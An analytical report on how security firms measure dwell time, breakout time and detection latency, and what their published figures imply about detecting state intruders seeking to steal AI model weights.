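# Dwell time, breakout time and detection latency: what incident response figures say about catching state intruders

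## What do dwell time, breakout time and detection latency measure?

Dwell time, breakout time and detection latency measure speed in computer intrusions. An intrusion is unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, lasting from the intruder's first foothold until defenders remove the intruder. Dwell time is how long the intruder goes undetected. Breakout time is how long the intruder takes to spread beyond the first machine. Detection latency is how long a defender takes to recognise something the intruder has done. Security companies publish dwell and breakout times every year, based on the intrusions they investigate and the networks they monitor.

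Readers usually want these figures to tell them whether a defender would notice a capable intruder in time. The deadline depends on what the victim has to lose. A hospital facing ransomware, malware that encrypts files to extort payment, needs to detect the intruder before encryption starts. An organisation whose main asset is a secret needs to do so before a copy leaves the network, because the theft cannot then be undone.

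AI developers hold a secret of this kind in their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, calls the weights the culmination of the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that go into training. It cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. They need only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. They also escape the developer's restrictions and monitoring. A government might want the weights for the same reasons a company would, and also for military or intelligence uses, so RAND includes high-priority operations by nation-states among the threats a developer should plan for. In this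 report, a state intruder is a hacking group that works for a government, usually to spy.

### One intrusion, hour by hour

Suppose a state intruder breaks into an AI developer. The company and the times are fictional.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Initial access: the intruder logs in to an engineer's laptop with a stolen password |
| Monday 09:48 | Lateral movement: the intruder moves from the laptop to a second machine |
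| Wednesday 14:00 | The intruder reaches the storage system that holds the weights |
| Thursday 22:00 | Copying out of the network begins |
| Friday 04:00 | Copying ends |
| Friday 06:30 | Security software raises its first alert |
| Friday 09:00 | An analyst reads the alert and recognises an intrusion |
| Friday 15:00 | Containment: the security team cuts off the intruder's accounts and machines |

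Each of the usual intervals runs between two rows of that table.

| Interval | Starts at | Stops at | Length here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | Initial access | First lateral movement | 48 minutes |
| Time to exfiltration | Initial access | First copying of data out of the network | 3 days 13 hours |
| Dwell time | Initial access | First detection | 4 days |
| Detection latency of the copying | Start of copying | Defender's recognition | 11 hours |
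| Time to contain | First detection | Containment | 6 hours |

The security company CrowdStrike introduced **breakout time** in 2018. Its *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) says the interval includes getting the foothold, looking around the network, gaining higher privileges, stealing credentials and moving to another system. Breakout time measures the attacker's speed, whether or not anyone notices the intrusion. But it also depends on the victim, since an intruder crosses a badly defended network faster, and CrowdStrike acknowledges this weakness.

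CrowdStrike treats breakout time as a deadline. Its "1-10-60 rule" recommends detecting an intrusion in one minute, investigating it in ten and remediating it in an hour, so as to confine the intruder to the first machine. In the fictional case, the intruder reached a second machine after 48 minutes, so a team that took the full hour to remediate would have been too late. CrowdStrike warned that meeting the rule might not be enough against Russian state groups.

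An intruder who finds what they want on the first machine has no need to move to another, so the intrusion has no breakout time. Spies sometimes work this way on edge devices (the routers, firewalls and VPN gateways at a network's boundary). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes groups that capture traffic passing through these devices to collect passwords and sensitive data without going deeper into the network. CrowdStrike's 2019 averages covered only intrusions in which it had detected lateral movement and could say who was responsible.

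**Time to exfiltration**, which Unit 42, the incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports, ends when data first leave. For a handful of documents, that is practically the same as when the last of them leaves. But RAND puts frontier models at terabytes of storage, so for model weights the measure may leave out a period, six hours in the fictional case, when the theft is under way and a defender could still interrupt it.

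*M-Trends 2024* (Kutscher, 2024), a report from Google Cloud's incident response firm Mandiant, defines **dwell time** as the period an attacker is on a system "from compromise to detection". Sophos, another security company, counts from the start of the attack, according to Channel Insider's *Sophos Releases 2025 Active Adversary Report, ID's Top Risks* (2025). These starting points can differ. If an attacker guesses passwords for a day before one works, the attack starts a day before the compromise.

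Dwell time ends at detection, which covers any way the victim learns of the intrusion. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) states that victims were the first to find the intrusion in 52% of its 2025 investigations, an outside party told them in 34%, and the intruders announced themselves in the remaining 14%. Among ransomware cases, that last share was 44%. A ransom note therefore ends dwell time just as an analyst's discovery does, so a short dwell time may only mean that the criminals finished quickly.

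Dwell time also ends at detection, whether or not the intruder has already taken the data. If the analyst in the fictional intrusion catches the intruder at 09:00 on Tuesday, before they have found the storage system, dwell time is one day and the weights are safe. Dwell time is still one day if the intruder finds the weights on Monday afternoon and copies them out overnight, before the analyst catches them at the same time on Tuesday.

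**Detection latency** deals with this by letting the analyst choose the starting point. Measured from initial access, it equals dwell time if the defenders are the first to detect the intrusion. In the fictional case, it is 43 hours measured from the intruder's arrival at the storage system and 11 hours measured from the start of copying. For weights, the most useful starting points are actions that come before the copying, because defenders must recognize one of those to have time to prevent it. Security teams often track a related measure, mean time to detect, which the security company Rapid7 defines as the average time between when a threat begins and when someone detects it. "When a threat begins" could refer to any of several rows of the table, so two teams can report very different means for the same events.

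An alert is also different from a detection. A product that raises an alert within a minute has a detection latency of one minute only if someone, or some automatic response, acts on it. In the fictional case, the software raised its alert at 06:30 and nobody read it until 09:00. Rapid7 notes that slow triage and queues of unread alerts lengthen detection times even when the signals appear early. According to Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), investigators often find afterwards that the evidence was in the logs, but that during the attack the victim's staff had to piece it together from several disconnected sources.

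### Where the figures come from

The companies that publish these intervals learn about intrusions in three ways.

Incident response (IR) is investigation and clean-up by specialists, usually after someone suspects a breach. The investigators arrive late and work backwards from the remaining traces to establish when the intruder got in. Mandiant's dwell times come from this kind of work, of which it did more than 500,000 hours in 2025. Unit 42's figures do too, and cover over 750 incidents. According to its *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), every one of these had escalated until the victim's own security team "called for backup". An IR caseload therefore consists of intrusions that somebody eventually noticed and that the victim could not, or did not want to, handle alone.

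Managed detection and response (MDR) is a service that watches a customer's systems continuously and acts on alerts. Sophos runs both MDR and incident response (IR) services, and its *It takes two* (2025) explains how their cases begin. IR customers call when they suspect an incident, or come through their insurer, while MDR customers nearly always learn of the incident from Sophos. An MDR caseload therefore contains many intrusions that the service stopped early, some of which would have become ransomware cases without monitoring. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 5 days for IR and 2 days for MDR in its cases for the year to October 2025. Some of that gap comes from better monitoring and some from case mix, the proportions of different kinds of intrusion in a firm's caseload.

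Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on laptops and servers, where it records activity and raises alerts. It sends these records, called telemetry, to the vendor from every customer's machines, including those where nobody has yet called for help. CrowdStrike sells EDR software, and its threat hunters and analysts supply the material for the company's yearly report. Because the software logs events as they happen, analysts can use telemetry to measure intervals in minutes and seconds, which an investigator who arrives weeks later often cannot reconstruct. Telemetry does not cover machines without the software, and many edge devices cannot run it, so an intruder may already have been in the network for some time when the first record appears.

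EDR and MDR overlap a good deal in practice because the people who run an MDR service rely heavily on endpoint records. The distinction is still useful because it shows whose intrusions are in the data and who set the start time for the measurement.

### Median, mean, quartile and record

A caseload holds hundreds of intervals, and a headline has room for one. Which one the publisher picks can matter more than anything that changed in the world that year. Take nine invented intrusions with these dwell times, in days:

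1, 2, 3, 5, 9, 14, 30, 120, 410

Four figures correctly describe this list of nine intrusions. The shortest time is 1 day. The lower quartile, a quarter of the way along the list, is 3 days, and the median, or middle value, is 9 days. The mean, the total divided by nine, is 66 days, which is longer than seven of the nine intrusions.

The mean and the median also react differently to long intrusions, and espionage intrusions tend to be long. If the last intrusion had lasted 4,100 days instead of 410, the median would still be 9 days, but the mean would jump to 476. If nobody had discovered that intrusion, it would be missing from the data, and the median would fall only to 7 days while the mean would fall to 23. The median is therefore a good guide to ordinary cases but not to extreme ones. Mandiant's overall median for 2025 was 14 days, which gave no hint that the median for espionage was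 122 days.

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal groups and a fastest case of 27 seconds. If breakout times are skewed like dwell times, with a few slow intruders raising the mean, then most intruders in the data were faster than average. The fastest case shows what is possible but is a poor guide to what a defender should expect. It also tends to fall as more intrusions are observed, even if intruders get no faster.

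Quartiles are the easiest of these figures to misread. Unit 42 found that the fastest 25% of intrusions in 2025 reached exfiltration within 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes the year before. The other three quarters took longer, but the figure doesn't show how much longer. Palo Alto Networks' own announcement described the 72 minutes as the time attackers needed "in the fastest cases", which sounds like a record, although about one intrusion in four was that fast or faster.

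Subtracting one of these published figures from another can give a misleading result. In Sophos' cases for 2024, the median dwell time was 2 days, and the median time from the start of an attack to exfiltration was 73 hours, or about 3 days. The difference suggests that defenders typically caught the intruder a day before any data left. But Sophos also measured the gap directly in ransomware, data theft and extortion cases, and found that the data left 2.7 hours before detection. In the following year's cases, it left 1.87 hours before detection.

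The medians describe different sets of intrusions. Dwell time covers all 413 cases, including many that the MDR team stopped before any data left the network. Time to exfiltration covers only cases where data did leave, which Sophos could confirm in 27% of cases. The 2.7-hour figure cannot show how often defenders fail to prevent data theft, because it excludes the intrusions they stopped in time. A gap of two or three hours is also an unreliable guide to espionage, because ransomware gangs commonly reveal themselves by encrypting the original data after copying it. A spy who has copied what they came for has no reason to do anything so noticeable. Sophos observes that an intruder who quietly removes data using valid credentials may go undetected until they contact the victim, "if they ever do".

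## How long do intruders go undetected, and why has the figure fallen?

Half of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 had lasted 14 days or less when somebody detected them, whereas the firm's median for 2011 was 416 days. Detection could have become about thirty times faster, but the median would also have fallen if Mandiant had simply taken on more intrusions of the kinds that come to light quickly. In that case, the fall would give an AI developer worried about espionage very little reason to expect to catch a state intruder within days, even with good defences.

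Median dwell time had dropped to 146 days by 2015, according to the news site SecurityWeek, and was 16 days in 2022. It fell to 10 days in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Mandiant (2025) described the 2024 rise as the first since it began publishing the report in 2010.

### Who notices first

Over the last four years of the series, victims have found more of the intrusions themselves. The last column of this table includes intruders who announced themselves.

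| Year | Median dwell time | Victim noticed first | Someone else told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16 days | 37% | 63% |
| 2023 | 10 days | 46% | 54% |
| 2024 | 11 days | 43% | 57% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 52% | 48% |

For the two latest years, Mandiant separates cases in which the intruders alerted the victim from those in which another outside party did. Other outside parties alerted the victim in 43% of cases in 2024 and 34% in 2025, while the intruders' share stayed at 14%. The increase in the share that victims detected themselves therefore came entirely from cases that another outside party would otherwise have reported.

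Dwell time varies considerably depending on who first reveals the intrusion. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives medians for 2024 of 10 days when the victim noticed first, 26 days when an outside party did, and 5 days when the intruder made contact. For 2025, CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) reports 9 days when the victim noticed first and 25 when an outside party did.

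Building a better security team won't necessarily save a company 16 days. Outsiders can only report intrusions that the victim hasn't yet found, so the external cases are mostly ones that had already gone on for a while. A team that improves will start to find some of these harder cases itself, perhaps on day 15 instead of day 26, and each of these late finds raises the internal median.

The overall median rose by three days in 2025, even though the medians for internal detection and external notification each fell by a day and cases moved from the slower group to the faster one. These numbers can all be right, because a median shows only the midpoint of a group. If more of the internally detected cases lasted 30 or 60 days and fewer lasted 10 or 12, the internal median would stay at 9 while the overall median went up. The cases that intruders announced may have become longer too. Either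 way, the rise did not come from a shift in who detects the intrusions.

### Two explanations for the long fall

Mandiant gives defenders much of the credit for the fall. When the median dwell time dropped from 16 days to 10 in 2023, Mandiant's Kutscher called it a big win for defenders, but acknowledged that ransomware had also helped lower the figure.

The timing favours this view. The median had already fallen by 270 days, or almost two-thirds, by 2015, whereas IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of organisations that have suffered a breach, dates the surge in ransomware to the lockdowns of 2020. Ransomware is therefore a poor explanation for that earlier fall. The growth in internal detection also supports this view, and IBM found it among a different set of victims. In its survey, security teams and their tools identified 33% of breaches in 2023, 42% in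 2024 and 50% in 2025.

Sophos points out that better detection can reduce the amount of ransomware in the data, because an attack that defenders stop before encryption counts as a network breach.

The other explanation is that more of the cases involve ransomware, where dwell time ends when the gang delivers its ransom note, however poor the victim's monitoring. The gang has good reason to do this early, because each extra day inside is another chance to be caught before it can demand money. A firm that takes on more of these cases will report a shorter median dwell time even if defenders are as slow to detect intruders as before.

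A small calculation shows how large this effect could be. It needs an assumption about how dwell times spread around their median. They cannot be negative, most are short and a few run to years, so a log-normal distribution is a reasonable choice: the logarithms of the dwell times follow a bell curve. The share of cases shorter than *t* days is then

share(*t*) = Φ( ln(*t* / median) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets the spread. With σ = 2, about two-thirds of cases lie within a factor of 7.4 of the median. If the median is 10 days, that range runs from a day and a half to about 74 days.

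A change in the mix of cases can lower the median dwell time even if defenders detect intruders no faster. Mandiant gives a median of 122 days for espionage cases in 2025. In a caseload made up entirely of such cases, replacing half with cases whose median is 5 days would lower the overall median to 25 days, and replacing four-fifths would lower it to 8.

But ransomware alone cannot have had this large an effect on the latest figures. According to CSO Online, it made up only 13% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. Even if every one of those victims learned of the attack on the first day, the other 87% of cases would have a median of about 20 days with σ = 2, compared with 14 for the whole caseload. That is still far below 146 days, let alone 416.

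The explanation is stronger if it covers every kind of intrusion that ends quickly, including extortion without encryption, and not just ransomware. It would account for the most if every case behind the 2011 median was espionage. Espionage dwell times would then have fallen from 416 days to 122, a factor of 3.4, and the arrival of quicker cases would account for the remaining factor of 8.7, from 122 days to 14. If Mandiant's 2011 caseload already included some quick cases, the espionage median that year was probably above 416 days, which would mean that espionage dwell times have fallen by more than a factor of 3.4.

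Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Detection of spies has probably improved over the period, but the headline figure overstates the improvement, possibly by a factor of almost nine.

### What happened when Sophos changed its sample

Sophos offers a more direct test because it splits its cases by service and by type of attack. Its overall median dwell time fell from 4 days to 2 in 2024, which Sophos (2025) attributes largely to the addition of MDR cases to a dataset that had previously come from incident response. The median for incident response cases alone was 7 days in 2024. If the earlier figure of 4 days came only from incident response cases, as Sophos' explanation implies, the median for those cases rose from 4 days to 7.

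MDR supplied roughly 70% of the 413 cases for 2024, and these differed from the IR cases in more than speed.

| Sophos cases, 2024 | IR | MDR |
|---|---|---|
| Share that were ransomware | 65% | 29% |
| Median dwell time, ransomware | 4 days | 3 days |
| Median dwell time, everything else | 11.5 days | 1 day |

The bottom row is the best evidence in any of these reports that monitoring shortens dwell time. In non-ransomware cases, victims with a team watching their systems typically learned of the intruder within a day, while those without one took more than a week. Sophos attributes the difference to detection engineering (writing and tuning the rules that raise alerts) and constant vigilance.

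Some of that gap must come from selection, however, because the MDR cases include many intrusions that the team caught in the first hours. A company without monitoring may never notice the same intrusion, or deal with it without calling anyone. So the same intruder in the same network could produce a one-day MDR case, an eleven-day IR case or no case at all.

In ransomware cases, monitoring seems to make almost no difference to dwell time, which is 3 days with it and 4 without. Sophos suggests that some steps of a ransomware attack, such as copying the data out, take a fairly fixed amount of time, which fits the idea that the gang's schedule determines the dwell time. But the MDR figure covers only the attacks that the team failed to stop before encryption, so the one-day difference doesn't show the full benefit of MDR against ransomware gangs. Sophos says that one big reason for these failures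 is unprotected machines, from which an intruder can encrypt files elsewhere on the network without triggering the victim's security software.

For the following year's cases, the published median rose from two days to three, although Sophos (2026) announced that it had "declined to three days". In the full report, Sophos writes that dwell time has "stabilized" at three days and, in the next sentence, calls this a decrease.

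The word "decline" fits the IR cases, where the median fell from 7 days to 5. It also fits if the latest headline figure of 3 days is compared with the 4 days that Sophos reported before it added MDR cases. But the previous headline figure was 2 days, so the most recent change is a small increase.

A change in the mix of MDR and IR cases cannot explain that increase, because MDR's share fell only from about 70% to 69%. IR cases became shorter, so MDR cases, whose median was 2 days, probably became longer. The increase may need little explanation, though, because Sophos' medians are in whole or half days, and a move from 2 to 3 is close to the smallest change that could show up.

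The improvement in IR looks larger, especially outside ransomware, where the median fell from 11.5 days to 6, but some of it may come from a change in what Sophos counted as an IR case. Sophos had begun selling the service by the hour, so customers could have something suspicious checked without paying for a full investigation. Investigations that start from an early warning sign are likely to find short intrusions. Sophos suspects the hourly service is why business email compromise attempts, in which criminals misuse a company's email accounts for fraud, increased fourfold in the data. It also added cases from Secureworks, a security company it bought in February 2025, including some from before the purchase. Sophos' IR customers may well have become faster at detection, but these figures don't show how much of the fall is due to that and how much to easier cases.

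### Why Mandiant's median has risen since 2023

Mandiant has offered two explanations for the rise from 11 days to 14. In his blog post on the 2026 report, Kutscher writes that it probably reflects attackers' growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. In the report itself, Mandiant attributes the rise largely to two kinds of case, long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers who use false identities to get hired as remote contractors and earn money for their government. Both kinds had a median dwell time of 122 days in 2025.

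If intruders have become better at hiding, detecting them is harder for a typical victim now than in 2024, but victims may be as good at detection as before if Mandiant merely handled more espionage cases.

Mandiant's figures on who the intruders were make it possible to estimate the effect of case mix. Espionage groups made up 8% of the threat clusters it observed in 2024 and 16% in 2025. A threat cluster is a set of activity that analysts believe to be the work of one actor. Assume for the moment that espionage had the same shares of cases, that its median was 122 days in both years, and that all dwell times are log-normal with σ = 2. The median of the remaining 92% of cases in 2024, *x*, must then satisfy

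0.08 × Φ( ln(11/122) / 2 ) + 0.92 × Φ( ln(11/*x*) / 2 ) = 0.5

The equation states that half of all cases were shorter than 11 days. Very few of those were espionage: the first term comes to only 0.009. Solving for *x* gives 9.3 days. Now keep the spies and everyone else exactly as they were, but double the spies' share. The new overall median, *m*, satisfies

0.16 × Φ( ln(*m*/122) / 2 ) + 0.84 × Φ( ln(*m*/9.3) / 2 ) = 0.5

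and the solution is 13.2 days. The larger share of espionage is therefore enough by itself to move the median from 11 days to about 13, which is more than two of the three days that need explaining. The choice of σ makes little difference. With σ = 1.5 the result is 13.0 days, and with σ = 2.5 it is 13.3.

Using shares of clusters in place of shares of cases is a bigger weakness. One group can break into dozens of companies while another breaks into one, so a sixth of the clusters may not account for a sixth of the cases. Financially motivated groups, for example, made up 41% of clusters in 2025, but SecurityWeek reports that only about 30% of the attacks had a financial motive. If espionage rose from 8% of cases to only 12%, the median would reach 12 days. If it rose to a little over 18%, the median would reach 14 days, and the rise in espionage would account for the whole increase.

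North Korean IT workers could also account for the missing day. The calculation groups them with the other cases, whose dwell times it holds constant, but they stay as long as spies do, and Mandiant names them as a cause of the rise. The share of financially motivated clusters also fell from 55% to 41% over the same period, and fewer quick criminal cases would push the median up.

In the model, the share of intrusions detected within a week falls from 41% to 38%, which agrees with the "marginal decrease" that Mandiant describes. The model fits longer cases less well, because nearly all of its growth is in intrusions of more than six months, whereas Mandiant saw a shift towards dwell times between one week and six months. Perhaps espionage and IT worker cases cluster more closely around four months than a log-normal curve allows, or perhaps some ordinary intrusions did become longer, which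 would fit Kutscher's remark about sophistication. On these numbers, case mix explains most of the increase, but defenders may also have become somewhat slower at detecting intrusions.

The same arithmetic applies to the fall before 2023. If the share of one kind of intruder changes by eight percentage points, the global median can move by a fifth in a single year, so readers can learn little about defenders from a change of a few days unless the publisher also reports who the intruders were.

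### Why IBM's figure is 183 days

IBM's latest survey found that organisations took a mean of 183 days to identify a breach, more than ten times Mandiant's figure, and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The Ponemon Institute conducts the survey for IBM, and the 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). News reports often quote the total of 247 days, which includes the time to contain the breach and so is not comparable with dwell time at all.

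Much of the remaining difference arises because IBM reports a mean and Mandiant a median. For a log-normal distribution, the mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which is 7.4 when σ = 2. The modelled Mandiant caseload for 2025 has a median of 13 days and a mean of about 200 days, or about 85 days with σ = 1.5. Mandiant's and IBM's cases could therefore have quite similar dwell times even though the reported figures are 14 and 183 days, but this depends heavily on how long the longest intrusions last.

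The surveys also count different events. IBM defines a breach as an event that potentially puts at risk records such as customers' personal details or other confidential data, and each breach in its 2025 edition compromised between 2,960 and 113,620 records. It therefore excludes intrusions that the security team stops before the intruder reaches any data. Sophos' MDR cases include many such intrusions, and these are among the shortest cases.

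IBM's survey includes accidents, and its overall figure would be higher without them. Human error caused 26% of the breaches in the 2025 edition and IT failures another 23%, so in about half of them there may have been no intruder to detect. Organisations identified these breaches sooner than most, after a mean of 162 days for errors by insiders and 167 for system errors, compared with 186 for stolen credentials and 192 for phishing.

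The figures also depend on the method. Mandiant's investigators reconstruct dates from logs and other traces, whereas Ponemon's researchers interview people who know about the breach. For the 2025 edition they conducted 3,470 interviews, with heads of finance and general managers as well as security staff. IBM warns that the sampling was not scientific, that nobody can calculate margins of error for the results, and that respondents may not have answered accurately. It also believes the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes, which ought to make the figure lower than for organisations in general.

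Some of IBM's detailed results are hard to believe as measurements of dwell time. Victims of denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website or service until it stops responding, took a mean of 178 days to identify the breach, but an organisation would normally notice such an attack within minutes. When the attackers themselves disclosed the breach, the mean was 183 days, whereas Mandiant's median for intruders who made contact was 5 days in 2024. Even multiplied by 7.4, that median comes to only 37 days. The means for all the causes IBM lists, from stolen equipment to attacks through a supplier, lie between 162 and 196 days. Intervals timed from logs would hardly be so similar for such different events. Interviewees may be reporting how long the organisation took to understand which records it had lost, or roughly recalling that it took about half a year.

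IBM's figure is therefore a poor estimate of how long an intruder can expect to stay. Its trend is more informative, because the survey has measured the same interval for years. The mean was 191 days in the 2017 edition, rose to 212 in 2021, and fell to 181 in 2025 before the small rise to 183. That is a drop of 4% over nine years, while Mandiant's median dropped by 90% between 2015 and 2025. The survey is too imprecise to settle why Mandiant's median fell, but if organisations had become ten times faster at detecting every kind of breach, some of that improvement should have shown up in IBM's mean. The flat trend fits better with a change in which cases reach Mandiant, or with faster detection of intrusions that were already short, which would lower a median but barely move a mean.

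## How fast do intruders move once inside?

Criminal intruders who spread beyond the first machine took an average of 29 minutes to do so in 2025, according to CrowdStrike (2026). A victim who notices after 14 days, the median in Mandiant's cases, is far too late to confine such an intruder to one machine. The latest averages for state intruders seem to be from 2018, and they range from 19 minutes for Russian groups to more than five hours for Iranian ones.

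### CrowdStrike's average since 2017

CrowdStrike's headline average has not always covered the same intruders, so the figures in this table do not form a single series.

| Period | Average breakout time | Intruders covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 hour 58 minutes | All |
| 2018 | 4 hours 37 minutes | All |
| 2019 | About 9 hours | Not specified |
| 2020 | 4 hours 28 minutes | Not specified |
| 2021 (September report) | 1 hour 32 minutes | Not specified |
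| 2021 (full year) | 1 hour 38 minutes | Criminals |
| July 2021 to June 2022 | 1 hour 24 minutes | Criminals |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | Criminals |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | Criminals |

Loeb (2019) reports the first two averages in *Russia*, an article for the news site Dark Reading. *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports the next two. CrowdStrike (2021) announced the figure of 1 hour 32 minutes, and CrowdStrike (2022) gave the first two for criminals alone.

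The 48-minute average for 2024 comes from CrowdStrike's statement that breakout was 65% faster in 2025. At 65% greater speed, breakout takes 1/1.65 of the time, so the 2024 average was 1.65 times the 2025 average of 29 minutes. The average fell by 19 minutes, or 40%. If "65% faster" meant 65% less time, the 2024 average would be 83 minutes.

The average breakout time more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2019 before it began to fall. Loeb reports that CrowdStrike suggested the first part of that rise may have come from more intrusions by slower groups and better security software on victims' machines. Criminals' growing share of intrusions may explain the second part. In 2018 they took 9 hours 42 minutes on average, about twice as long as intruders overall, so a larger share of them would have raised the average even if no group had slowed down. By 2020, criminals were behind 79% of the hands-on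 attacks that CrowdStrike saw, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The size of the fall in average breakout time therefore depends heavily on the starting year. The 2025 average is a quarter of the 2017 average but about a nineteenth of the 2019 average. Comparing criminals only with criminals is fairer, and their average fell by a factor of 20, from 9 hours 42 minutes in 2018 to 29 minutes in 2025.

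It is also possible to estimate how much faster than the average a typical criminal is. In the year to June 2022, when the average was 84 minutes, CrowdStrike found that about 30% of criminals broke out in under 30 minutes. If breakout times follow a log-normal distribution, these two numbers are enough to work out the median *m* and the spread σ:

*m* × e^(σ²/2) = 84  and  Φ( ln(30/*m*) / σ ) = 0.3

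The solution is a median of 51 minutes with σ = 1.0. If the spread was the same in 2025, that year's average of 29 minutes corresponds to a median of about 18 minutes, and about nine in ten breakouts would happen within an hour.

A team that followed the 1-10-60 rule and took the full hour to remediate would usually have been too late in 2025 to keep a criminal on the first machine. Dmitri Alperovitch, CrowdStrike's co-founder and then its chief technology officer, was promoting the rule when the latest overall average breakout time he cited was close to two hours, and the company still recommended it in 2021. The first two steps are still useful, because on the same model about two-thirds of the criminals who eventually broke out would not yet have done so after 11 minutes, when a team following the rule has detected and investigated the intrusion. The team would then have to isolate the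 machine at once. A 2019 commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, similarly concluded that stopping Russian groups may require software that quarantines a machine without waiting for a person.

### The 2018 ranking of state groups

CrowdStrike (2019) published separate averages for four countries and for criminals.

| Intruders | Average breakout time, 2018 |
|---|---|
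| Russian state groups | 18 minutes 49 seconds |
| North Korean state groups | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Chinese state groups | 4 hours |
| Iranian state groups | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| Criminals | 9 hours 42 minutes |

CrowdStrike's announcement mentions more than 30,000 cases, described in one place as breach attempts the company stopped and in another as intrusions it investigated. The averages cover fewer cases because they exclude intrusions in which CrowdStrike detected no lateral movement or identified no culprit. The announcement doesn't give the number of cases for each country. If the Russian average came from a few dozen intrusions, one unusually busy group could have set it.

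Alperovitch argued that breakout time is a good measure of an intruder's skill. Sophisticated tools may show only a large budget, because an attacker with enough money can buy malware or an exploit for an unknown flaw. Moving from the first machine to a second requires people who can explore an unfamiliar network, gain higher privileges and steal credentials, and CrowdStrike treats their speed as evidence of their skill.

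Alperovitch expected differences in victims' defences to even out over time, because the groups attack many industries and regions. This holds only if the differences are random. If one country's groups regularly choose victims with weaker defences, their average breakout time will stay low however many cases CrowdStrike adds.

The ranking is also an unreliable measure of skill, because a long breakout time has several possible explanations. A short one is good evidence that an intruder can move quickly, but a long one could mean that the intruder was struggling, was busy with other victims or preferred to wait. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary called China "relatively, even embarrassingly slow" because of its four-hour breakout time, which assumes that Chinese groups were trying to be fast.

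The Russian average is so short that the data can include hardly any intrusions in which the group waited long before moving. If one Russian group had waited a week (10,080 minutes) before leaving the first machine, it would take at least 535 other Russian breakouts, all instantaneous, to bring the average down to 18 minutes 49 seconds. So either Russian groups almost never waited, or the intrusions in which they did are missing from the data. The second is quite possible, because an intruder who moves slowly and carefully is harder to detect, and CrowdStrike could only time the movements it detected.

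Alperovitch wrote that CrowdStrike planned to publish more detailed breakout data, but the company does not appear to have published an average for any country since. Its headline figures for 2024 and 2025 cover only criminals, and its August 2026 announcement, CrowdStrike (2026), contains no breakout time. The only averages for state groups are therefore eight years old. There is no particular reason to assume that state groups have sped up as much as criminals have, but if they had, Chinese groups would now break out in about 12 minutes.

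More recent evidence of state groups' speed is about how they get in. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes two Chinese groups that exploited React2Shell, a critical flaw in widely used web software, within 24 hours of its disclosure in December 2025. A Belarusian group used another new flaw against a Ukrainian government body about 20 hours after a researcher published it. State groups can evidently work fast when delay would give victims time to install a patch. But these intervals are measured from the disclosure of a flaw, so they do not show how soon a group moved to a second machine.

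### Why a spy may be slow by choice

Looking for other machines and stealing passwords both generate activity that security software can detect. An intruder in a hurry has to do a lot of both in a short time. One who has months can read the files on the first machine, learn who works on what, and wait for an administrator to log in and leave credentials behind. When that intruder moves to another machine, the move may look like an ordinary employee login.

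Sophos notes that intruders under pressure to outrun defenders may make more noise than they intend. Criminals in a hurry to demand a ransom accept that risk. A spy has no such deadline and, if detected, stands to lose access that may have taken months to obtain, along with tools that defenders will recognise the next time.

Edge devices make waiting even easier. A group that intercepts traffic on one, like those Kutscher describes, might stay there for months before logging in to a server, or never log in to one. If it does, CrowdStrike's software may first detect the intruder on that server and measure breakout time from then, so a breakout that took months could be recorded as taking minutes.

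Intruders can break out quickly and still stay for a long time. The average dwell time in CrowdStrike's investigations rose from 85 days in 2018 to 95 in 2019, which CrowdStrike's *Know Your Attackers* attributes to state-sponsored and other advanced groups that took measures to remain undetected. Those groups may still have moved beyond the first machine within minutes. A spy with a single foothold loses access if the laptop's owner reinstalls Windows, so there is good reason to get onto a second machine quickly and be patient afterwards.

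An AI developer cannot infer from the 2018 ranking of breakout times that a Chinese group would take four hours to move beyond the first machine, or that a Russian group would reveal itself by moving quickly. Defenders who look only for bursts of activity in the first hour would miss an intruder who takes one small step a week.

### From the first machine to the data

Other companies time later stages of an intrusion, where the typical figures are in hours or days.

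| Stage reached | Company | Time after initial access or start of attack | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second machine | CrowdStrike | 29 minutes | Average, criminals only |
| Attempt to access the directory server | Sophos | 3.4 hours | Median |
| Data leaves the network | Unit 42 | 72 minutes | Fastest quarter |
| Data leaves the network | Unit 42 | 2 days | Median |
| Data leaves the network | Sophos | 79 hours | Typical case |

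The directory server in Sophos' figure runs Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions. An intruder who controls it can gain access to most of the Windows machines in the network. Sophos writes that intruders' attempts on it "sped up by 70%" over the previous year. If that means 70% less time, the earlier median was about 11 hours, and the change was bigger than the 65% that CrowdStrike reports for breakout time. Over the same period, the time from the attempt to the attack's detection rose by 16%.

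An intruder in Sophos' cases typically tried the directory server on the first day and did not take data until the fourth. This gives defenders days to interrupt the theft, but when data was stolen, they typically noticed about two hours afterwards. Of the victims, 84% employed fewer than 1,000 people. A large AI developer should have more staff watching its network, but it also has a much larger network for an intruder to search.

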